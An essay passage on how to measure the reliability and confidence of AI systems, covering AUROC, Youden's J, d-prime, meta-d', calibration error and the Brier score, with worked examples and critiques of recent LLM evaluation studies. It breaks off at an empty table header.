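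The later account also judges a belief by what else the process behind it would produce, as with the broken calculator. Goldman describes Nelson, who believes a complex mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. Nelson can't be wrong about it, but his belief is unjustified because confused reasoning usually leads to error.

Goldman leaves open whether a process's "tendency" to produce true beliefs means how often it actually does so or how often it would in other possible situations. He thinks ordinary usage is vague here because people assume that the two rates are about the same. They can differ greatly for System A, whose accuracy depends entirely on the class. Goldman also considers a world in which a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, so that wishful thinking usually produces true beliefs. He is unsure what to say about this case, but one suggestion he makes is to count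 only a process's success in situations that nobody has arranged to fit the beliefs. A tester who fills a class with true claims similarly arranges the situation to fit System A's answers.

### A track record without reasons

Internalists hold that a belief is justified only if the believer has access to good reasons for it, so a record of being right isn't enough. Hila (2024) applies a version of this view to AI in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, holding that language models can reliably pass on information but have no reflective justification for it, and that only reflective justification produces knowledge. Hila also worries that people who get used to reliable answers will stop trying to understand them.

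Goldman replies to internalists with the case of someone who formed a belief on good evidence and has since forgotten the evidence. He argues that the belief is still justified, even though the person can no longer defend it.

Another reply doesn't depend on rejecting internalism. Even if the system lacks reasons for believing a claim, its user can have one, namely that the system separated true claims from false ones in a test on similar claims. Hila's own standards allow this, since they require people who can't see for themselves why a claim is true to evaluate the reliability of its source. But the strength of this reason depends on the test. A user who learns that System A has called a claim true has no more reason to believe it than before.

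The internalist objection applies equally to accuracy and discrimination, because both are track records. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, raise a related problem that does distinguish between the two. They argue that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a specific case. They want AI systems to make these limits clear while the user is deciding whether to rely on an answer. Accuracy does not measure this, because a system can be accurate but overstate its certainty, or fabricate answers but flag them as unverified.

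Type 2 discrimination, which concerns a system's confidence in its own answers, measures part of what Karnatak and colleagues want. They also want users to be able to inspect and contest the basis of an answer, and to have their own knowledge taken seriously. No score for accuracy or discrimination shows whether a system allows this.

### Good separation with a badly set threshold

A system can score true and false claims so that they separate perfectly and still state many falsehoods. Suppose it gives every true claim in a test a score above 60 and every false claim a score between 40 and 60. With a threshold of 60 it makes no mistakes, but with a threshold of 30 it accepts every claim, as System A does. AUROC is perfect in both cases, but at the lower threshold a user who sees only the verdicts gets no benefit from the scores.

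A supporter of measuring discrimination can reply that a bad threshold is easier to fix than bad separation. The system's operator can raise the threshold from 30 to 60 without changing the model, but no threshold would help a system that gave true and false claims the same scores. This reply works for people who can see the scores and set the threshold, but chatbot users usually can't. They need to know how well the verdicts themselves separate true claims from false ones. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate measures this. In the example, it is 100 percentage points with a threshold of 60 and 0 with a threshold of 30.

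ChatGPT's results on the research hypotheses could come from a low threshold for accepting claims or from a poor ability to tell true claims from false ones. Cicek and colleagues describe a strong predisposition to call statements accurate, which suggests a low threshold. But if a model accepts nearly all the hypotheses, its verdicts could be much the same whether it ranks them well or badly.

GPT-5 mini was given each hypothesis ten times, so the number of "true" answers can serve as a rough score. Accepting a hypothesis only after ten "true" answers would remove some false alarms. However, the model was wrong all ten times on about 100 of the 719 hypotheses. Any of these that were unsupported had the highest possible score, so no threshold could have rejected them without rejecting every hypothesis. Separate counts for supported and unsupported hypotheses would show how much of the problem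 a stricter threshold could fix.

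## How discrimination is calculated

A tester can try every threshold on a system's scores to find out whether a better one would help. Suppose a system gives three true claims the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false claims the scores 0.6 and 0.3. At a threshold of 0.95, it accepts nothing. As the tester lowers the threshold, the system accepts one more claim each time the threshold passes a score. Each true claim it accepts adds 1/3 to the hit rate, and each false claim adds 1/2 to the false-alarm rate.

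| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 0.80 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| 0.65 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| 0.50 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 3/5 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/5 |

The *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar) plots these pairs of rates, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. Every curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the system accepts nothing, and ends in the top right corner, where it accepts everything. If the scores rank every true claim above every false one, the curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top. If the scores are unrelated to truth, the two rates rise about equally and the curve stays close to the diagonal.

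AUROC is the area under this curve. In the example, the curve has a height of 2/3 across the left half of the graph and 1 across the right half, so the area is 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, or about 0.83. Counting pairs gives the same answer. Three true claims and two false ones make six pairs, and the true claim has the higher score in five of the six. The exception is the pair in which the true claim scores 0.4 and the false one 0.6. The two methods agree because each false claim takes up half the width of the graph, and the height of the curve there is the share of true claims that score above it. For a Type 2 test, the tester does the same calculation with the system's confidence in its right and wrong answers.

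AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the system halved every score, the true claims would score 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, and the false ones 0.3 and 0.15. Five of the six pairs would still be in the right order, so AUROC would still be 0.83. But at a threshold of 0.5, the system would reject every claim, and its accuracy would fall from 3/5 to 2/5.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

Many systems give a verdict without a score, which leaves only one point on the graph. The point's height above the diagonal is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, known as *Youden's J*. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the hit rate and the share of false claims that the system rejects. It equals (1 + J)/2, so the two measures rank systems in the same order. Balanced accuracy is 50% for System A and 80% for System B. The area under the straight lines joining the point to the ends of the diagonal is also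 (1 + J)/2, so balanced accuracy is the AUROC of a system with only two possible scores.

Recent work recommends these measures for LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' responses. Developers use them to compare how often different models do something, such as break a safety rule. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges tested on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke the rules. The strict judge caught 63 of the 83 and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses. The lenient judge caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The lenient judge is more accurate (90% to 85%), but the strict judge has the higher J (0.61 to 0.49).

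Collot and colleagues prefer J because it shows how much of a real difference between models a judge will pick up. If a share *x* of a model's responses break the rules, the judge will flag a share equal to

hit rate × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x).

When *x* rises by 10 percentage points, the flagged share rises by 10 × J points. If two models' true rates are 10 points apart, the measured gap would therefore be 6.1 points with the strict judge and 4.9 with the lenient judge.

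This formula leaves out sampling noise, which increases with false alarms. Suppose the models' true rates of rule-breaking are 2% and 5%, and each gives 1,000 responses. The measured gap would be about 1.8 points with the strict judge, with a standard error of 1.7, and 1.5 points with the lenient judge, with a standard error of 1.3. The lenient judge would be slightly better for identifying which model broke the rules more often, despite its lower J. In simulations that included sampling noise, Collot and colleagues found that balanced accuracy picked the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary accuracy. However, they drew each judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the simulated judges were worse than chance.

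Other researchers recommend chance-corrected agreement, such as Cohen's kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes judges that gave the same verdict on most responses but had agreement coefficients near zero, because nearly all the responses belonged to one category. Collot and colleagues reject kappa for choosing a judge, partly because it can fall towards zero when one category is rare, even if the judge handles that category well. The two measures mostly serve different purposes, since kappa is suited to comparing judges when nobody knows the right verdicts, whereas J requires responses with known verdicts.

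A tester who knows a judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate can also correct the judge's scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It would score a model that is right 50% of the time at 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time at 84%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from each score and dividing by J, which is 0.60 here, recovers the true figures, since (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50 and (0.84 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.90.

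The correction is risky when J is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. It also fails if J changes with the model whose answers are being marked. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested Mistral Large as a judge of biology answers. Its J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. At 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the judge's score becomes an error of about 11 points after correction. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models made the more accurate one appear clearly less accurate. Because a judge's J can differ greatly between classes of responses, Fiedler advises researchers to report it separately for each model before relying on corrected scores.

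### Sensitivity and the criterion

J also depends on the threshold. In the example with five claims, J ranges from 0 to 2/3 as the threshold moves, even though the scores stay the same. Signal detection theory is meant to separate the quality of the scores from the position of the threshold, even when the tester has only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. This requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed.

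In the standard version, the scores of true claims and the scores of false claims each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve for true claims is further to the right. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two centres:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.95) is 1.64. If the threshold is at *k*, then z(hit rate) is the centre of the true claims minus *k*, and z(false-alarm rate) is the centre of the false claims minus *k*. Subtracting the second from the first cancels *k*, so d′ doesn't depend on the threshold when the assumptions hold.

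The position of the threshold has its own measure, the *criterion*:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

It is 0 when the system rejects true claims as often as it accepts false ones, and negative when the system leans towards accepting.

A system with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 has a J of 0.60, while one with rates of 0.95 and 0.50 has a J of 0.45. But their d′ values are about 1.68 and 1.64, so under the theory they are almost equally able to tell true claims from false ones. Their J values differ mainly because the first system's criterion is 0 and the second's is more lenient, at −0.82. If the second system's operator moved its criterion to 0, its rates would become about 0.79 and 0.21 and its J would rise to 0.59. J better describes the verdicts that users get now, while d′ estimates what the system could do with a better threshold.

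An instruction can sometimes move the criterion. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave three language models two-way classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing. In some runs, the prompt warned that one answer carried a high risk. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer in all three tasks, as did the other two models in most cases. In 23 of 27 comparisons, d′ showed no clear change, but one of GPT-5's d′ values differed by 41% depending on the warning. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, moves the criterion less cleanly. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli found that it also changed AUROC. A different temperature can change the answer itself as well as the confidence attached to it.

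When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, *z* is infinite. A common remedy, which Dai and Wang (2026) use in *Beyond 0–100*, their study of confidence scales, is to add half a case to each of the four counts (true claims accepted and rejected, false claims accepted and rejected). For System A in the class of 90 true claims and 10 false ones, the hit rate becomes 90.5/91 and the false-alarm rate 10.5/11, which gives a d′ of about 0.85 even though System A treats every claim alike. In the class of 50 true and 50 false claims, the same remedy gives a d′ of 0. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* describes a d′ of about 0.5 as low and about 1.0 as moderate, so System A would seem to have some ability to tell true claims from false ones in the first class. A tester should be suspicious of any d′ calculated from few false claims when a rate is close to 0 or 1.

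### When one group of scores is more spread out

*k* cancels out only if the two bell curves are equally wide. Suppose the scores of false claims have a centre of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of true claims have a centre of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. At a threshold of 0, the hit rate is 84% and the false-alarm rate is 50%, so d′ is 1. Raising the threshold to 2 changes the rates to 50% and 2.3% and doubles d′ to 2, even though the scores are the same.

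With several thresholds, a tester can check for this by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate). Bell curves produce a straight line whose slope, *s*, is the standard deviation of the false claims divided by that of the true claims. A slope of 1 means equal spreads, and in the example the slope is 0.5. A corrected measure of sensitivity takes the slope into account:

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)].

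In the example, dₐ is 1.26 at both thresholds, and AUROC is 0.81.

Systems with different spreads can also have the same AUROC but suit very different uses. A system with equal spreads and a d′ of 1.26 would have the same AUROC, 0.81, as the system with unequal spreads. But if users can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, the system with unequal spreads accepts 50% of true claims and the one with equal spreads accepts 23%. If they can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 50%, the system with unequal spreads accepts 84% and the one with equal spreads accepts 90%. AUROC doesn't show these differences because it averages the hit rate over all false-alarm rates, including many that no user would tolerate.

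The slope is not always easy to estimate for language models. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli studied Type 2 confidence, comparing right and wrong answers. For Llama-3-8B-Base on trivia questions, the plotted line had a slope of 0.78, while a model fitted to the same data gave a ratio of spreads of 1.17. In a later study, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, he grouped the confidence scores differently, corrected the marking, and found a slope of 1.18. The estimates disagree even about whether confidence varies more for right or wrong answers.

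### Confidence in round numbers

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for one, but the replies are often too coarse to rank answers well. Dai and Wang asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. For every model, the three most common replies made up 78% to 92% of the total, and no model used more than 28 different numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 for 68% of its answers.

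AUROC counts a tie as half a pair in the right order, so ties pull it towards 0.5. If the system with five claims rounded its scores to the nearest of 0, 0.5 and 1, the true claims would have 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and both false claims would have 0.5. Two of the six pairs would be in the right order and four would be tied, so AUROC would fall from 0.83 to 0.67. Ties also limit the choice of threshold. A user who wants only the safest tenth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers can't select them by confidence, because the strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts 68% of all answers.

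Some of Dai and Wang's figures are hard to reconcile. They report that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the answers it gave a confidence of 100, and on 78% of all its answers, so a confidence of 100 was almost no evidence that an answer was right. If those figures described a single set of questions, AUROC could be at most about 0.57, however well the model ranked its other answers, but they report 0.79. Their figures are averages over three sets of questions, but averaging seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

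They also found that a scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100 for every model they compared. The evidence comes from a measure called meta-d′, whose use on such data is disputed. Another way to reduce ties is to calculate confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns to words. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, for example, asks a model whether it knows an answer and divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". This produces a continuous score but requires access to the model's probabilities.

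### The dispute over meta-d′

Type 2 discrimination depends partly on Type 1 ability, since a system that is only guessing can't tell which of its answers are right. *Meta-d′* is meant to account for this in two-choice tasks. It is the d′ that would produce the observed confidence ratings in an ideal observer, who uses all the available information to judge confidence. Dividing it by the system's actual d′ gives the *M-ratio*. If d′ is 2.0 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75, which means the system's confidence reflects only part of the information behind its answers.

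Servajean and Servajean recommend using meta-d′ whenever it is applicable. Across their nine combinations of model and task, the AUROC for confidence had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio when judging whether sentences were positive or negative than Mistral-Medium-2508 had when separating speech from writing. The researchers conclude that AUROC partly measures how good a model is at the task itself.

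The M-ratio is more useful for studying self-knowledge than for choosing a system. A model with a lower M-ratio can still be better at deciding which of its answers to use if its d′ is high enough. For example, a model with a d′ of 3 and an M-ratio of 0.7 has a meta-d′ of 2.1, while a model with a d′ of 1 and a perfect M-ratio of 1 has a meta-d′ of only 1. The first model gives more right answers, and its confidence also separates them better from the wrong ones. This example contradicts the argument in *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, that a model with a higher d′ and a lower M-ratio would do worse at deciding which of its answers to use than a less accurate model with a higher M-ratio.

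Researchers disagree more sharply about open-ended questions, such as "Who wrote this novel?" Servajean and Servajean say that testers can apply meta-d′ to these questions by relabelling the answers as correct or incorrect, but concede that this may violate the measure's assumptions. Cacioli dropped the M-ratio because open-ended questions offer no choice between two alternatives, and he argues that relabelling doesn't help. If correctness replaces that choice, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio has to be close to 1, and any remaining variation reflects unequal spreads. In his data, the M-ratios calculated this way ranked the models almost exactly as the slopes did (rank correlation 0.95).

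Cacioli's objection seems right, and it also applies to the finding about the 0–20 scale. Dai and Wang used multiple-choice questions and open-answer mathematics problems, and they calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from the models' confidence in right and wrong answers. Their M-ratios may therefore be a poor measure of how efficiently the models used the information available to them. A shorter scale may still help, but AUROC would be a safer way to test this.

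As a replacement, Cacioli measures how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right:

(information that confidence gives about correctness) ÷ (total uncertainty about correctness).

The score is 0 if confidence never varies, as in Cacioli's hypothetical model that always reports 90%, and 1 if confidence shows exactly which answers are right. The measure works for open questions and doesn't require the data to follow a bell curve. But random patterns in a finite sample make confidence look informative even when it isn't. Cacioli estimates this effect by shuffling the confidence scores among the answers, then subtracts it from the score.

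### Picking the right option from four

On multiple-choice questions, a tester can score every option and calculate one AUROC across the whole set. This pooled AUROC measures how often a right option scores higher than a wrong one, usually from a different question, so chance is 50%. It differs from the share of questions on which the right option scores higher than every other option on the same question, for which chance is 25% with four options.

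Accuracy can be high while pooled AUROC is low, or the reverse. Suppose that on one question the right option scores 0.9 and the three wrong options score 0.8, while on another the right option scores 0.3 and the three wrong options score 0.2. The right option scores highest on both questions, so accuracy is 100%, but the pooled AUROC is only 0.75 because the right option that scores 0.3 ranks below the three wrong options that score 0.8. Now suppose that on every question one wrong option scores 0.9, the right option 0.8 and the other two 0.1. The pooled AUROC is 0.67, but accuracy is zero because the right option never scores highest.

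*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) confuses pooled AUROC with the share of questions on which the right option scores highest. The paper scored answers using patterns in a model's internal activity and tested the scores on 500 science questions, most with four options. The pooled AUROC for Qwen-2.5-1.5B was 0.693. The paper then states that the right option beat all three alternatives on 69.3% of questions, compared with 33.3% by chance. Chance with four options is 25%, and results elsewhere in the paper show that the method picked the right option for this model 61.1% of the time.

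No fixed formula converts between AUROC and the rate of picking the right option. If all the scores were independent and followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.693 would correspond to picking the right option about 46% of the time. The actual rate was higher, at 61.1%, possibly because some questions raise or lower the scores of all their options together, which distorts comparisons between questions but not the choice within one. Cacioli also found a large gap between two tests that he had expected to agree. Llama-3-8B-Instruct picked the right option from four on 97.5% of trivia questions, which corresponds to a d′ of 3.31, but its confidence in its own free answers gave a dₐ of only 1.39.

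## The case for scoring stated probabilities

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a system can rank its answers perfectly and still give them misleading scores. Supporters of a third view therefore ask the system for a probability on each item and score that probability directly.

Rabanser and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the harm that miscalibrated confidence can do. A software team has an AI agent review proposed code changes and automatically blocks a change when the agent is more than 85% confident that it has found a bug. After a month, the team discovers that warnings with 90% confidence were right only 55% of the time, so the policy has blocked dozens of sound changes. If those warnings had been right 90% of the time, as stated, the team could have chosen a sensible threshold in advance.

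Scoring stated probabilities is much older than language models. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) says that weather forecasters used it to check experts' judgements about rain long before computers could produce forecasts, and that it makes no difference whether a person or a machine produces the probability. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) dates the general theory to the 1970s, when meteorologists, economists and psychologists had uses for it.

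### Making honesty the best policy

A badly chosen scoring rule can reward exaggeration. Suppose a system estimates that an answer is 70% likely to be right, and its penalty is the absolute difference between the probability it states and the outcome (1 or 0). Stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Stating 100% gives 0.30, so the system lowers its expected penalty by overstating its confidence.

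The Brier score squares the difference, which removes this incentive. Saying 70% now gives an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for saying 100% and 0.25 for saying 50%. If the system believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The system can't change the last term by choosing a different *p*, and the first term is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

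Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It penalizes wrong answers given with certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does, since a single wrong answer at 100% makes the penalty infinite. Gemini 3.1 Pro would receive an infinite penalty on Dai and Wang's questions, because it was wrong on about a fifth of the answers it rated at 100.

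Under a proper score, a system gets its best expected score by stating the probabilities it believes, but those beliefs can still be poor. The incentive also works only on a system that responds to the score, for example because its developers trained it to.

### Why calibration is not enough

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

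ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average stated probability − share right|.

Cacioli's two imaginary models show what this measure misses. Model E assigns every answer a 90% probability and is right 90% of the time. Model F is right 80% of the time, and assigns 95% to its right answers and 60% to its wrong ones.

E has an ECE of 0. F's confidence is 5 points too low on 80% of its answers and 60 points too high on the other 20%, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16. E is better by this measure, although only F's confidence helps in choosing between answers.

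F could reduce its ECE to 0 by assigning 80% to every answer, but its probabilities would then no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. ECE is therefore not a strictly proper score. It also depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin, F's ECE would be only 0.08, because its underconfidence in right answers would cancel part of its overconfidence in wrong ones.

The Brier score puts F ahead:

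- E: 0.9 × (1 − 0.90)² + 0.1 × 0.90² = 0.090
- F: 0.8 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.074

If F switched to saying 80% every time, its Brier score would rise to 0.16.

*Truth in Contrast* reports a case in which ECE was misleading. One of its methods estimates the probability that a claim is true by comparing how likely a language model is to write the claim when told to be factual and when told to be non-factual. ECE was much lower in Hindi (0.06) than in English (0.16), even though the Hindi probabilities were worse at separating true claims from false ones (AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.78 in English). The Brier score was 0.231 in English and 0.248 in Hindi, where it was almost the same as the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The low ECE in Hindi came partly from probabilities clustered near 50%.

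### The three parts of the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate them, the tester groups together all the answers with the same stated probability.

*Calibration error* is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its answers that were right. It resembles ECE, but squaring gives large gaps more weight. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between the share right in each group and the share right overall (the base rate). It is high when the stated probabilities sort the answers into groups with very different success rates. *Uncertainty* is the base rate times (1 − the base rate), which is the Brier score a system would get by always stating the base rate.

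| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Model F | 0.074 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.074 |

All of F's penalty is calibration error. An operator with enough marked answers could discover that "95%" from F means certainly right and "60%" means certainly wrong, then relabel the numbers and reduce F's Brier score to 0. Relabelling can't help E, because all its answers carry the same number.

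But F would lose its lead over E if it gave its wrong answers a probability of 70% instead of 60%. Its Brier score would then be 0.100, worse than E's, even though it would still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. So a tester who cares mainly about discrimination can't rely on the Brier score to rank the more discriminating system first.

Resolution also differs slightly from discrimination. A system that said 0% for every true claim and 100% for every false one would have the highest possible resolution, because anyone could recover the truth by reversing its probabilities. Its AUROC would be 0, and the Brier score would count the reversal as calibration error.

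Systems A and B can be included in the comparison if their operators attach accurate probabilities to their verdicts. In the class of 90 true claims and 10 false ones, A accepts everything, so the accurate probability for every claim is 90%, and A's Brier score is 0.090. For B, the accurate probability is 97% for the claims it accepts, since 72 of those 74 are true, and 69% for the claims it rejects, since 18 of those 26 are true. This gives B a Brier score of about 0.075, which is better than A's even in the class where A is more accurate. Most of B's "false" verdicts were wrong, but they identified claims that deserved less confidence, which a probability can express.

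### Fifteen agents on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration, discrimination and the Brier score separately for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used the 26 tasks left after an earlier check for errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. After finishing, it reviewed the full record of its work and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

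Their overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. They chose the Brier score because an agent can be well calibrated without discriminating, or the reverse, and the score penalises both faults. Their further claim that it rewards agents only when both are good is too strong, since Model E would get 0.91 on their scale with no discrimination at all, and F would get 0.93.

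Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stayed about the same or, in some of the newest models, fell. The combined score rose on τ-bench and changed little on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that on GAIA, models got better at estimating how often they succeed but not at predicting which tasks they would fail.

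On τ-bench, all the agents were severely overconfident, with only modest improvement in the newer Claude models. For most agents, confidence did not distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. With just 26 tasks, small differences between agents are weak evidence.

An agent that is rightly confident in its solution seems overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The researchers found errors, such as wrong reference answers, in 24 of the original 50 tasks, and compared results on the full set with results on the other 26. Leaving out the faulty tasks improved predictability more than any other part of reliability, mostly through better calibration.

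The discrimination figures may be too low. The published formula counts only pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence than the failure, whereas AUROC normally gives half credit for a tie. As written, the formula would give Model E 0 instead of 0.5. Agents that state their confidence in round numbers produce many ties, so the formula would understate how well they discriminate.

### Which part has improved?

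A single Brier score can't show whether a system has become better at spotting its errors or has just lowered its stated probabilities. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, use it as their main measure but also report ECE and AUROC, which makes the difference visible. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and predict whether its answer is right. Easy questions produce few mistakes to learn from, so a probe trained on them becomes overconfident on hard ones. To produce more mistakes for training, the researchers disrupted the language model with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They then used the probes on the undisturbed model.

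This improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 comparisons on hard questions, mainly through better calibration. AUROC fell in 6 of the 12. For one probe, which predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had answered difficult science and mathematics questions correctly, the results were:

| | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.423 | 0.219 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.455 | 0.100 |
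| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.741 | 0.708 |

The probe had become slightly worse at finding wrong answers, but someone who saw only the Brier score might think it had become twice as good. The language model was right on 36.6% of these questions, so a probe that gave every answer a 37% chance of being right would have scored 0.232. The original probe scored far worse, even though it ranked the answers fairly well.

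*Truth in Contrast* also found this when it compared ten methods. A version of P(True) had the best average AUROC, 0.694, but its Brier score of 0.269 was worse than the score from always giving a probability of 50%.

Supporters of the Brier score can answer that it measures the probabilities as the user receives them. If nobody will correct an overconfident system, its overconfidence is a real fault, and the score should include it. A developer deciding what to fix needs the score's separate components, which can be calculated from the same data with Murphy's formula. The objection is therefore strongest against publishing only the total score, as a ranking by Rabanser and colleagues' combined score would.

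### Easy questions and hard ones

Uncertainty is largest, at 0.25, when half of a system's answers are right, and falls towards 0 as the share of right answers approaches 0% or 100%. A low Brier score may therefore reflect the difficulty of the questions more than the quality of the probabilities. Two of the probes that Hager and colleagues trained for Gemma-3-12B discriminated almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.673 and 0.676. One had a Brier score of 0.028 on grade-school science questions, and the other had a score of 0.269 on much harder ones. Gemma got 97% of the easy questions right, so a probe that gave a probability of 97% every time would also have scored 0.028.

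A model's Brier score can improve as the model becomes more accurate, even if its stated confidence is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If a model always states its overall success rate as its confidence, and that rate rises from 50% to 90%, its Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Rabanser and colleagues describe their reliability measures as independent of accuracy, but the Brier score depends on it.

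A *skill score* adjusts for this by comparing the system with one that always states the base rate:

skill = 1 − Brier score ÷ uncertainty.

E has a skill of 0 and F has a skill of 0.54, which reflects the usefulness of their confidence much better than their unadjusted scores of 0.090 and 0.074. Skill is negative if a system does worse than the constant forecast. The adjustment has a small drawback: because the base rate comes from the test itself, the score is no longer exactly proper, though the effect shrinks as the test gets larger.

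The Brier score can rise because the probabilities get worse, not only because the questions get harder. The score of Hager and colleagues' basic probe for the model Phi-4 rose from 0.219 on one hard set, where the model's accuracy was 68%, to 0.312 on a harder one, where it was 55%. Uncertainty accounted for only 0.03 of the increase, about a third. The rest came from worse probabilities, as ECE rose from 0.106 to 0.250 and AUROC fell to 0.502, about the level of chance. Rabanser and colleagues also found that calibration and discrimination were both somewhat worse on harder GAIA tasks, though this varied between models.

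Neither the Brier score nor the skill score can replace accuracy when a system rates its own answers. A system that answered every question wrong and assigned each answer a 0% probability of being correct would have a perfect Brier score, but its answers would be useless. A Type 1 test doesn't have this problem, because confidently rejecting a false claim is the right verdict.

### Systems that give no usable probability

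Many systems give only an answer or a verdict. A tester could treat each verdict as a probability of 0% or 100%, but each error would then score 1 and each correct verdict 0, so the Brier score would equal the error rate. The third view would then measure the same thing as per-item accuracy.

The obvious solution is to ask the model for a number. Rabanser and colleagues considered other methods, including reading a model's internal probabilities, training a separate predictor and having another model judge the work, but rejected them as impractical for ordinary users of leading commercial models. These users usually can't see internal probabilities and may not have marked examples or money for a judge. They argue that results based on self-ratings show the calibration that people can get from such models.

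But a self-rating isn't necessarily a probability. The agents' prompt describes 61–80 as "Good confidence, minor doubts" and 81–100 as very confident. An agent that succeeds on 65% of its attempts fails on more than a third of them, which most people would consider more than a minor doubt. It might follow the verbal description and choose a higher number, and the researchers would then record overconfidence that came partly from the scale. If they couldn't read a number in the agent's reply, they substituted an estimate based on the number of errors during the task, which isn't the agent's stated probability.

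A system's operator can turn any informative score into a usable probability by checking how often past answers with that score were right. The same correction would fix Model F. It requires answers already marked right or wrong, on questions similar to those the system will face, because probabilities learned on easy questions can transfer badly to hard ones, as Hager and colleagues' probes show. A user without such data can still sort answers by their scores, which is enough for the method below.

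### Accuracy against coverage

An *accuracy-coverage curve* shows how accuracy changes when a user ignores the answers in which a system is least confident. Coverage is the share of answers the user keeps. The tester sorts the answers by confidence, keeps the most confident 10%, then 20% and so on, and plots the accuracy of the kept answers at each level. At 100% coverage, the curve shows ordinary accuracy. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the curve is flat apart from chance variation.

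| Share of answers kept | Accuracy of Model E | Accuracy of Model F |
|---|---|---|
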